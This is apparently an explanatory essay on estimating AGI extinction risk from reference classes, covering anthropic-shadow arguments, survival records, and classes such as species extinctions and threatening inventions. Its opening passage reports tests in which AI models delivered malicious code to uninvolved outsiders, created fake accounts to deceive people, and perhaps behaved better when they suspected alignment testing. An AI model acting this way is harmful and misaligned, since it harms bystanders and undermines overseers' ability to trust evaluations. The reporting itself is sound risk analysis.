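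The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models' rates ranged from zero to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. When Mythos 5 didn't deliver an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, not concern about harm. Anthropic's newer models attacked in at most 1% of runs. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion.

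These results support part of the agential objection. Unlike an asteroid, the models changed their methods when something blocked them and kept working towards the goal, sometimes at the expense of people who had nothing to do with it. But the harm looks much more like a side effect than the result of hostility. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely motive was to complete the assigned task, although they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. However, the fake accounts in AISI's test show that a model may deceive outsiders to complete a task.

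These incidents support only limited conclusions. The models were doing exercises in which they were assigned to attack computers, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other situations. None of the incidents involved killing anyone, so we can't infer from them whether a system would keep going if people were dying.

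The models were also far less capable than they would need to be to cause a global catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. For that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, whereas an agent trying to eliminate scattered survivors might have to keep going for years.

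## Whether our own survival distorts the comparison

If an asteroid had killed all our ancestors, we would not be here to find its crater. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that may arise because only observers who exist can collect evidence. Freitas-Groff lists it among the objections to his own comparison.

Known threats might give too low a figure for AGI for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The geological record may make natural risks look lower than they are, in which case we should raise the estimates for asteroids and volcanoes. Or natural risks may really be low, and so a poor guide to new risks such as AGI, in which case we should leave them out of the average.

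### How a record could hide past disasters

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that our record of past catastrophes is misleading because it cannot include any that would have prevented our existence. These missing catastrophes are the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model covers a single period of the past. A catastrophe happens in that period with probability P, and if it does, humans survive with probability Q. Among people who exist afterwards, the chance of having a catastrophe in their past is

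PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top line is the chance that the catastrophe happens and people survive it. The bottom line is the total chance that people survive, with or without a catastrophe. Dividing the true probability P by this fraction gives the factor by which the record understates the risk:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In their example, an eruption on the scale of Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption, so 550 planets still have people. Only 50 of those 550, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

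The factor depends mostly on how lethal the event is. For a rare event it is roughly 1/Q, so if the event has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the record would understate its probability by only about a tenth. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković had already introduced this ratio, as an "overconfidence parameter", in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In the later paper, he and his colleagues conclude that past frequencies are no guide to the risk of an event nobody could survive.

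Even on their account, the effect is limited to hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency researchers estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. Astronomers can count asteroids near Earth's orbit and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and those observations depend much less on whether Earth has been lucky.

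A collapse of the vacuum of space is the hardest case because the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and live to report it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a way to put an upper bound on this risk without relying on the fact that Earth has survived. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such events are rare.

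Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing model of when habitable planets formed and multiplied the number forming at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region of space survives to time t if catastrophes strike it once every τ years on average. With τ at one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than to last 5 billion, so it would be surprising to find ourselves on a planet as young as Earth. They ruled out average intervals shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and shorter than 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

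That puts the risk of vacuum collapse at no more than about one in a billion a year, which would add only 0.001 in a million to Freitas-Groff's total of 18.1 in a million for all sixteen entries.

### How long it takes to produce an observer

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their own upper bound on natural risk for a similar bias. The bound, 1 in 87,000 a year, comes from our species' 200,000 years of survival. But humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could date a fossil. If so, anyone able to do the calculation would find a long record, even if natural risks were high and our ancestors had simply been lucky. The researchers call this stage "observerhood", and they tried four models of how a species reaches it:

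- A single breakthrough is equally likely every year.
- A single breakthrough becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several breakthroughs have to happen in sequence.
- Observerhood takes a fixed time, with no element of chance.

If a single breakthrough is equally likely every year, the bias is small. Even when the expected wait for it is far longer than 200,000 years, the bound only rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The most cautious bound rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

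When the risk of extinction is high, a species that develops science slowly will probably die out first. Suppose the breakthrough needed for science takes a million years on average, but a species typically dies out after 1,000. The few species that make the breakthrough would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a survival record about that long. Humanity's record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against so high a risk.

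A fixed waiting time rules out those early successes. If observers always took exactly 195,000 years to appear, every species able to study its past would find that it had survived at least that long, and on this analysis only our last 5,000 years would be informative. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has a 61% chance of surviving 5,000 years, so our record couldn't exclude that rate. The models with a rising chance or several steps have the same problem only when the timing is almost fixed. For a record like ours to be typical at the cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, the model with several steps needs about sixteen in sequence, which puts the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

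Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence about the timing implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Anyone who believes we were that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have arrived early. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing of such developments isn't fixed. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, a difference of more than 100,000 years between populations.

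### Why long survival is good evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that there is no bias to correct, whatever the timing. He starts with a case called Supervolcano, in which there is an unknown chance P of an eruption before each generation on Earth, and each eruption has a known chance of killing everyone. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, learns how often eruptions have happened. None of them killed everyone, since he is alive. Thomas asks whether Jack should expect P to be close to the frequency he observes.

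To answer this, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She would have seen a fatal eruption if one had happened, so her own survival does not distort her evidence. She can estimate the chance of an eruption from its frequency, as she would estimate the bias of a coin from many tosses. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect the chance they assign to an eruption. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate.

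The factor of 5.5 leaves out part of the evidence, which is why it seems to contradict this. Suppose a planet has had one eruption in eleven periods, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The table compares how well two possible values of P explain that history.

| | P is 1 in 11 | P is 1 in 2 | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
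| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that, among planets with survivors, a single eruption in eleven periods is more typical of the dangerous kind. But very few planets of the dangerous kind have survivors. When both facts are included, the evidence favours a 1 in 11 chance of eruption per period over a 1 in 2 chance by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would give the same ratio for the same two chances of heads.

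The match is not a coincidence. The chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

C × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

where C is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The lethality of eruptions appears only in Q^k, which is the same for every value of P and so can't favour one value over another. The rest is the ordinary formula for coin tosses, which is highest when P equals the observed frequency, k/n. Ćirković and colleagues use an equivalent formula when they extend their model to several disasters, so their own mathematics supports Thomas here.

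In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival can be evidence, which some people still doubt because nobody could have observed the alternative. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. A player who plans to keep the same gun will survive both rounds about half the time, while one who plans to switch will do so about once in 1,000. If survival were no evidence, it wouldn't matter which gun the player used next.

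Another objection is that every survivor sees a reassuring record, even if the danger was great. Will Howard raised this in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. In his example, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, puts it back, and loses if it is red. After many rounds, the organiser offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Everyone who gets that far has seen only green balls, so they will all draw again, whatever is in the jar. Howard first called this irrational. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating was the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

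For example, suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 1%. After ten draws, about 107 players with the dangerous jars are left, and 904 with the safer ones. The survivors' average risk on the next draw is about 3%, so as a group they are right to prefer another draw to the 10% gamble. The 107 with dangerous jars are badly wrong about their own risk, but some people will be wrong whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

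Thomas finds the same omission in the bias models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They assume that humans became observers at some point, then calculate the probability of surviving 200,000 years at each extinction rate. But a species is more likely to become observers if its extinction rate is low, so the fact that we did is evidence about the rate. The models also leave out our knowledge that this happened within the 200,000 years.

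Let T be how long the species lasts, S the time it takes to reach observerhood, t the 200,000 years so far, and μ the annual extinction rate. The full evidence is that T is at least t, and t is at least S. Its probability is

P(T ≥ t ≥ S) = F(t) × e^(−μt)

where F(t) is the chance that a species which has lasted until now has become an observer by now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that natural risks don't affect how quickly this happens. In that case F(t) is the same for every μ and drops out of the comparison. What remains is e^(−μt), the formula behind the original bound, so 1 in 87,000 stands even if observerhood takes a fixed 195,000 years. If frequent disasters also slowed the development of science, the evidence against a high rate would be even stronger.

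The same correction strengthens Tegmark and Bostrom's result. Counting all 13.7 billion years without a vacuum collapse as evidence raises the minimum average interval from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

### Where a critic could disagree

Thomas's argument depends on a disputed view about self-locating evidence, which is information about who or where one is rather than what the world is like. He assumes that if Jill knew the chance of an eruption, her confidence that one would happen would equal that chance. This assumption becomes controversial when eruptions affect how many people ever live.

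Suppose Jill forgets who she is and knows only that she is a person. Her chance of being Jill is 1 in 10 in a world of ten people and 1 in 100 in a world of a hundred. Learning that she is Jill therefore favours the smaller world by ten to one. It also favours fatal eruptions, because they keep the total number of people small. Her confidence in a fatal eruption can match the known chance of one either before or after she learns who she is, but generally not both.

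Thomas does the matching afterwards. He thinks people should match their confidence to known chances in normal situations, and that ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on what someone with total amnesia ought to believe. A critic could insist on matching before, which leads towards the doomsday argument. That argument holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because our early place in history would be less surprising if history were short.

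Rejecting Thomas's premise doesn't bring back the anthropic shadow, though. Under the self-sampling assumption, one of the two main rules in this debate, people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in the actual world. The other, the self-indication assumption, also gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applies both rules to the Cold War. She supposes that it had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, each equally likely at the outset. Given that we survived, both rules favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, as ordinary updating does.

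Taylor's example has only one inhabited planet. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden considered two planets, where the chance of extinction per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Someone who starts out undecided and survives one period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36% under self-indication, and to 39% under self-sampling. Another commenter, Trammell, attributes this small difference to the doomsday argument and thinks it misleading to call it an anthropic shadow.

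The shadow returns in full only if we compare ourselves solely with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. (Philosophers also call this comparison group a "reference class", but it consists of observers, not extinction threats.) Crisford considers that choice arbitrary and doubts that anyone could define "the same stage" for alien life. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still treats the choice of comparison group as an unsolved problem, so the question remains open. But neither of the main rules supports the original claim, and Trammell knows of nobody who has argued for the rule that claim would need. Thomas seems right that our survival is good evidence of low natural risk.

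The starting figure hardly depends on who is right. Once the apparent confusion between centuries and years is corrected, the nine natural hazards on Freitas-Groff's list add up to about 0.03 in a million a year, out of a total of 16.8. Multiplying all nine by 5.5 would raise the list's average by less than 1%. To double the average, the shadow would have to make natural risks look nearly 600 times smaller than they are. The shadow would also have little effect on the man-made entries. If a nuclear war would leave survivors 999 times in 1,000, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction factor of at most 1.001.

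### Leaving out the natural risks

The other worry applies even if there were no hidden catastrophes. A species that has lasted long enough to study its own past will usually face low natural risks, but no similar selection has applied to the risks it has only just created. The owner of a riverside house that has stood for two hundred years can be fairly sure that severe floods are rare there, but the age of the house is no evidence about wiring installed last month. Thomas's argument strengthens this worry, because the more firmly our survival shows that natural risks are low, the clearer it is that they differ from risks nobody has lived with for long.

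Freitas-Groff notes that the objection doesn't affect all his examples, because several are man-made and too recent for much selection to have taken place. One can therefore recalculate the starting figure from those entries alone: bioterrorism, biological attacks in wartime, climate change, nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. They add up to 16.8 in a million a year, so their unweighted mean is 2.8 in a million. Over fifty years that comes to

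50 × 0.0000028 = 0.014%

or about 1 in 7,100. Freitas-Groff's figure for the whole list was 0.0054%, so leaving out the other ten entries raises it about 2.6 times.

Those ten entries supplied only 7% of the total, so removing them hardly changes the sum, which is now divided by six instead of sixteen. The increase is modest because, with equal weights, dropping ten of sixteen entries can raise the mean to at most 2.7 times its original value (sixteen divided by six), even if all ten were zero.

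Doubts about the biological estimates matter about as much, as the next table shows. All the rows except the first use equal weights.

| Entries included | Mean annual chance, in a million | Over fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sixteen, with Freitas-Groff's weights | 1.08 | 0.0054% |
| Six man-made threats | 2.80 | 0.014% |
| Six man-made threats and global pandemics | 2.40 | 0.012% |
| Man-made threats without bioterrorism | 1.12 | 0.0056% |
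| Man-made threats with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original biological figures | 0.82 | 0.0041% |

The man-made threats have almost the same average as the original list if bioterrorism is excluded, and a lower average if the original biological figures are used. Leaving out the natural risks affects the geometric mean much more. It rises about nineteenfold, from 0.000365% to 0.007% over fifty years, mostly because the list no longer includes hazards with a probability close to zero.

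On Freitas-Groff's separate list of per-event risks, leaving out the natural hazards has the opposite effect. Without the two asteroid entries, the mean falls from 0.12% to 0.005%. Those entries are poor measures of lethality, but the reversal illustrates that natural disasters are a small annual risk largely because the worst ones are rare. A large asteroid may still be as deadly as anything people have built. The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply the frequency of natural disasters to AGI, but a much weaker reason not to use them to study how people might survive a global catastrophe.

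### New risks have no long record

Switching to man-made threats gives a better match for AGI, but it also gives up the best evidence in the class. A record of survival can only rule out rates of extinction that would probably have ended it. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Applying the method behind the 1 in 87,000 bound to that period gives

e^(−μ × 80) = 0.1

so μ is about 0.029, or nearly 3% a year. This is more than 50,000 times the estimate for nuclear war on Freitas-Groff's list. That estimate may be reasonable, but the fact that we are still here does almost nothing to confirm it.

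There is no survival record yet for superhuman AGI. If such systems arrived and humans survived the next ten years, the same method would give an upper bound of 23% a year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 230 years of survival. If most of the danger came in the first few months, the years before AGI existed would provide no evidence about whether humans would survive those months.

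Tegmark and Bostrom include "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among the catastrophes they cover, and treat it as unrelated to anything humans do. Their bound of about one in a billion a year would therefore apply to machines sent here by another civilisation. They warn that it doesn't apply in general to disasters that become possible only once people have developed a particular technology, so it would not cover machines built on Earth.

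## What other reference classes give, and how to choose among them

The known threats give a starting figure of about 0.005% over fifty years. Most of the other classes Freitas-Groff considers give far higher figures. All the estimates in the table are his.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean over fifty years | Geometric mean over fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
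| Extinctions after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Extrapolation from AI incidents so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The arithmetic mean for species extinctions is more than 1,200 times the mean for known threats. No correction to the list of known threats changes its mean by nearly that much, so the choice of reference class matters more than the details of the list.

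### Extinctions after a more capable species appears

People who worry about AGI often point to what humans have done to other animals. Freitas-Groff turns this analogy into a frequency by asking what share of existing species die out when a much more capable one appears. He gives this reference class more weight than any other and has no strong view on whether its figure is too high or too low as an estimate of the risk from AGI.

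About half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) went extinct between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, as people spread across the world. Freitas-Groff uses the figures for humans, but he also divides them by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. He does this because other apes and primates are fairly intelligent too, and as far as he knows none of them has ever driven another species extinct.

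| Losses linked to humans | Undivided | Divided among great apes | Divided among primates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera (groups of related species) | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.076% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

For genera, he divides by 4 and 72 instead.

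The division makes sense if AGI is like a great ape species picked at random. There is then a 1 in 8 chance that it resembles humans, and a 7 in 8 chance that it resembles an ape that wiped out nothing:

1/8 × 50% + 7/8 × 0% = 6.25%

Dividing by 450 lowers the chance that AGI resembles humans to 1 in 450. The divisor is therefore a guess about how likely AGI is to have whatever made humans so destructive, and the number of living ape species is an odd basis for that guess. If biologists decided that there were sixteen great ape species, the estimate would halve, even though we would have learned nothing about AGI.

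The good point behind the division is that intelligence alone isn't enough. Freitas-Groff cites Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Anyone who argues that a cleverer newcomer will displace its neighbours has to explain why only one ape did so. The obvious explanation is that humans build up knowledge over generations, make complex tools and cooperate in large groups. But superhuman AGI would probably do all of that at least as well as people, so it belongs with humans rather than gorillas. Dividing by eight therefore looks like too large a discount, and dividing by 450 looks much too large.

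Without the division, however, the class contains only one newcomer, and people picked it because of the damage it did. The 50% also measures the share of victims among the species this newcomer met, not how often newcomers cause extinctions.

Invasive mammals provide a larger sample. They bring abilities that are new to the ecosystem, though they aren't always cleverer than the animals they meet. In the data that Freitas-Groff uses, each introduced predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores had no effect.

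He then has to convert these long-run figures into fifty-year ones. If AGI changed the world only as fast as a new biological species does, the human cases would imply practically no extinctions within fifty years. If the pace depended on computation instead, AI could do as much computing in fifty years as humans had done in their whole history, and the full figure would apply. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities, and his fifty-year mean is about three-quarters of the long-run one. (His detailed section puts the fifty-year mean at 8.2%, not the 6.7% in his summary, so one of the two is probably out of date.)

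### Why most newcomers don't cause extinctions

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looks at the causes of extinction as well as the rate. Most predators never wipe out their prey. The prey evolve defences, and if the prey become rare, the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. A predator usually causes an extinction only if the prey has had no time to adapt and the predator can live on something else.

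Humans often met both conditions. They ate many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species as it disappeared. They also reached the Americas and Australia suddenly, and those continents lost 62–80% of their megafauna. In Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors, the loss was 11–26%.

AGI would meet the first condition in one sense, since people have no evolved defences against it. But people can adapt within years and, as Freitas-Groff points out, may get to design AGI, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans turned out. AI doesn't yet meet the second condition. It still depends on people for electricity and chips, so an AI system that killed everyone would cut off its own supply, as a predator does when it eats its only prey.

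This way of looking at extinction also gives a reason to prefer the species class to the class of known threats. Extrapolating from deaths in car accidents suggests that cars have practically no chance of killing everyone, but this is useless for estimating the risk from AGI because cars don't copy themselves or compete with people. Steinhardt notes that AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and that AI systems may learn to coordinate and seek power. Epidemics, invasive species and organised groups of humans have done great damage through similar abilities. AI might also displace people gradually by outcompeting them, without any single disaster, and a list of asteroids, pandemics and wars omits that possibility.

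The causes seem a better guide than the percentages. The 6.7% figure depends on a doubtful divisor, whereas the two conditions give researchers things to check, such as whether AI could keep itself running without human help.

### Inventions that once seemed threatening

Freitas-Groff also considers ten past inventions that a reasonable person might have feared would cause extinction. None did, but the estimated base rate must still be above zero. If each invention had a 5% chance of killing everyone, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten would cause extinction.

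To get a figure above zero, he starts from a Jeffreys prior, a standard way of representing near-ignorance about an unknown probability p. Its density is proportional to

p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

This is symmetrical around one half, so the estimate before any evidence is 50%. If every invention independently has the same chance p of causing extinction, the probability that n of them all turn out harmless is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this gives

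p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − 1/2)

which is the shape of a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and n + 1/2. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so the new estimate is

(1/2) / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

For ten inventions, that is 1/22, or 4.5%. Human survival counts as evidence here for the same reason it does with natural risks, even though nobody could have recorded an extinction.

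The estimate depends on what counts as a threatening invention, and Freitas-Groff counts them in three ways. Counting inventions one by one gives a fifty-year estimate of 0.6%, which corresponds to about 81 inventions. Grouping them into categories gives 5%, or about nine inventions, and the third method gives 6.3%, or about seven.

It depends even more on the initial 50%. The Jeffreys prior carries as much weight as a single observation. With any beta prior of that weight, observing n harmless inventions divides the initial estimate by n + 1.

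| Initial estimate | After 10 harmless inventions | After 81 harmless inventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.5% | 0.61% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.091% | 0.012% |

Most of this answer comes from a prior chosen beforehand, even though a reference class is meant to supply the prior. Few people would have given each of those inventions an even chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff accepts that the figure is probably too high, because it leaves out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived, and suggests treating it as something like an upper bound.

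He also calculates a more extreme bound, the value of p at which n harmless inventions in a row would have only a 1% chance of occurring. For ten inventions, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.01 gives 37%. He calls this the 99th percentile, which is slightly misleading because the 99th percentile of the beta distribution for ten inventions is about 28%. By either figure, ten harmless inventions can't rule out a risk of one in four.

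The record is more useful for arguing against very high estimates. If inventions that looked as threatening as AGI typically had a 50% chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving ten of them would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Someone who puts the risk from AGI at 50% therefore needs a reason to think it is unusually dangerous, even among inventions that alarmed people.

### Defects, AI incidents and past catastrophes

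The remaining classes are less informative. For product defects, Freitas-Groff's estimates range from about 1 in 5 billion (the chance that a defect in meat kills someone) to 58.5% (the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years). The average of 2.3% depends mostly on how serious a defect has to be before it counts, and it's hard to say which defects are comparable to human extinction.

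Incidents with today's AI systems look like a more natural comparison, but they have killed few people. Freitas-Groff fitted twelve curves to the annual numbers of people harmed and extrapolated each to eight billion deaths. Nine gave zero, and the other three were all power laws. None of the twelve passed a test of whether it fitted the data, and he considers the class uninformative about extinction. (The geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean, which is normally impossible, because he replaced the zeros before calculating only the geometric one.)

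Steinhardt counts catastrophes that killed many people without coming close to extinction. He finds eleven events since 1500, all wars, famines or epidemics, that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That gives such an event about a 2% chance of happening in any year. The frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so he estimates that events killing 10% have about a 0.2% chance per year.

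Extending the same line to 100% would give 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, and the result doesn't fit our survival record. At that rate, humans would have had practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years. Wars and epidemics were different for most of that time, but the mismatch is so large that the line must bend sharply downwards before it reaches 100%. Steinhardt's rates are therefore better evidence of how often something kills a tenth of humanity than of how often something could kill everyone.

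He also observes that none of the many technologies people have developed has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. The fact that AI is a new technology therefore shouldn't alone raise anyone's estimate far above the historical rate. The abilities that AI shares with epidemics, invaders and armies should raise it.

### Averaging across the classes

Freitas-Groff averages his classes, giving most of the weight to species, then to the known threats, and much less to the rest. The arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032%. Weighting the five classes in the table equally would give an arithmetic mean of 2.6% and a geometric mean of 0.086%.

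As with the list of known threats, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice, because the species figure and the figure for asteroids and pandemics describe different ways that AGI might behave, and the forecaster doesn't know which is correct. A geometric mean suits several rough estimates of the same quantity.

Each weight in the arithmetic mean is then the probability that a given description fits AGI. If AGI is equally likely to be like a newly capable species, with a 6.7% risk, or like a known threat, with a 0.0054% risk, the total risk is about 3.35%. The geometric mean of the two figures is only about 0.19%.

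With an arithmetic mean, though, a high figure can dominate even with very little weight. Someone who was 95% sure that AGI belonged with the known threats, and gave the other 5% to the species class, would get 0.34%, more than sixty times the known-threats figure. Even with full weight, the known threats would add only 0.0054 percentage points. So anyone who accepts this average should focus on the species class, where the evidence for 6.7% is weak, and can almost ignore arguments about the exact risk from bioterrorism.

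The average is also only as sensible as the reasons for including and weighting each class. An optimist could add a class with a frequency of zero, and a pessimist could add one with a frequency of 100%. Even a 3% weight on the pessimist's class would nearly double Freitas-Groff's average.

The averages are higher for takeover than for extinction. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year arithmetic mean for the share of human resources that AGI would control is about 16%. The reference classes include the resources that humans took from other species and those that governments and companies control. Past inventions are also different evidence about takeover than about extinction, because none has caused extinction but several have transformed the world. He was surprised by how much higher the takeover average was, and the gap is probably more reliable than either average.

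### No single correct class

The reference class problem, long known to philosophers, arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts this definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007).

They illustrate it with a rodeo. A thousand people attended but only ten paid, so a randomly chosen spectator has a 99% chance of having sneaked in. Ten of the spectators were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid. Three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. (With these exact numbers he must have paid, since nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven and only ten people paid, but that's an accident of the example.)

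A traditional rule is to use the most specific class with reliable data. Alfred's most specific class is Canadian former boy scouts, but he is the only one. AGI has the same problem, because nothing else is at once an alleged extinction threat, a potentially more capable newcomer and an alarming invention. Another proposal is to use a class that nobody could divide further in a way that changed the probability. Roth and Tolbert point out that limited data can never confirm that a class meets this standard.

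They show that the problem gets easier when someone makes many predictions. If two models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, researchers can check what happened to those patients and find out that at least one model is wrong. This method needs many cases, so it can't settle a single one, and the arrival of superhuman AGI may be a single case.

### When a reference class ends the argument too early

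Eliezer Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* objects to people who name a reference class and then treat any further argument as a sign of bias. He accepts that reference classes work for students predicting when they will finish their homework, because the next assignment is about as similar to their many earlier ones as those are to each other. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

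Yudkowsky argues that predictions about AI are different, and that people end up playing "reference class tennis". One blogger put self-improving AI in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubled every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to pick a comparison, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was right.

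Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He thinks people should compare the concepts each side relies on, including how well those concepts have worked before. Yudkowsky prefers to drop the labels, list the actual events and ask how much can be inferred from them about the new case.

The known threats do poorly on the second test. Without the label, the evidence consists of some craters, small biological attacks, expert guesses and zero human extinctions. AGI is arguably no more different from an asteroid than an asteroid is from a terrorist, so it fits into the class. But the class is so varied that we can learn little about a new member from the earlier ones.

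The phrase "outside view" adds to the confusion because people now use it for counting similar cases, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, or distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Research on forecasting supports counting similar cases but provides much less evidence about the other uses. It's clearer to name the reference class, say how many cases it contains, and admit when it is really an analogy.

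Freitas-Groff agrees that reference classes should be only a starting point for discussion. He finds the tennis objection informative but "not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread between them shows which estimates are reasonable and what someone has to believe to reach a particular number. Among his classes, only the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived supports an extinction risk well above 50%. Someone with an estimate that high is probably relying on a similar comparison or on arguments that go beyond base rates.

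The last of these points is the most convincing. The range depends partly on which classes he chose, and a different researcher could have made it wider or narrower. But the gap between 0.005% and 6.7% reflects a real disagreement, largely about whether AGI would be one more hazard or a more capable competitor.

### Does AI have a reference class at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no good reference class. They call this "a matter of degree, not kind", since no reference class is ever uniquely correct. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political crises are harder to forecast from past cases, and extinction from AI is harder still. They reject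 animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, because none of these is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. There is no similar way to use small AI accidents to estimate the frequency or damage of large ones.

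A good track record wouldn't validate the estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. So even an enormous forecasting tournament couldn't show whether people who give AGI a 0.005% risk are better calibrated than people who give it 1%.

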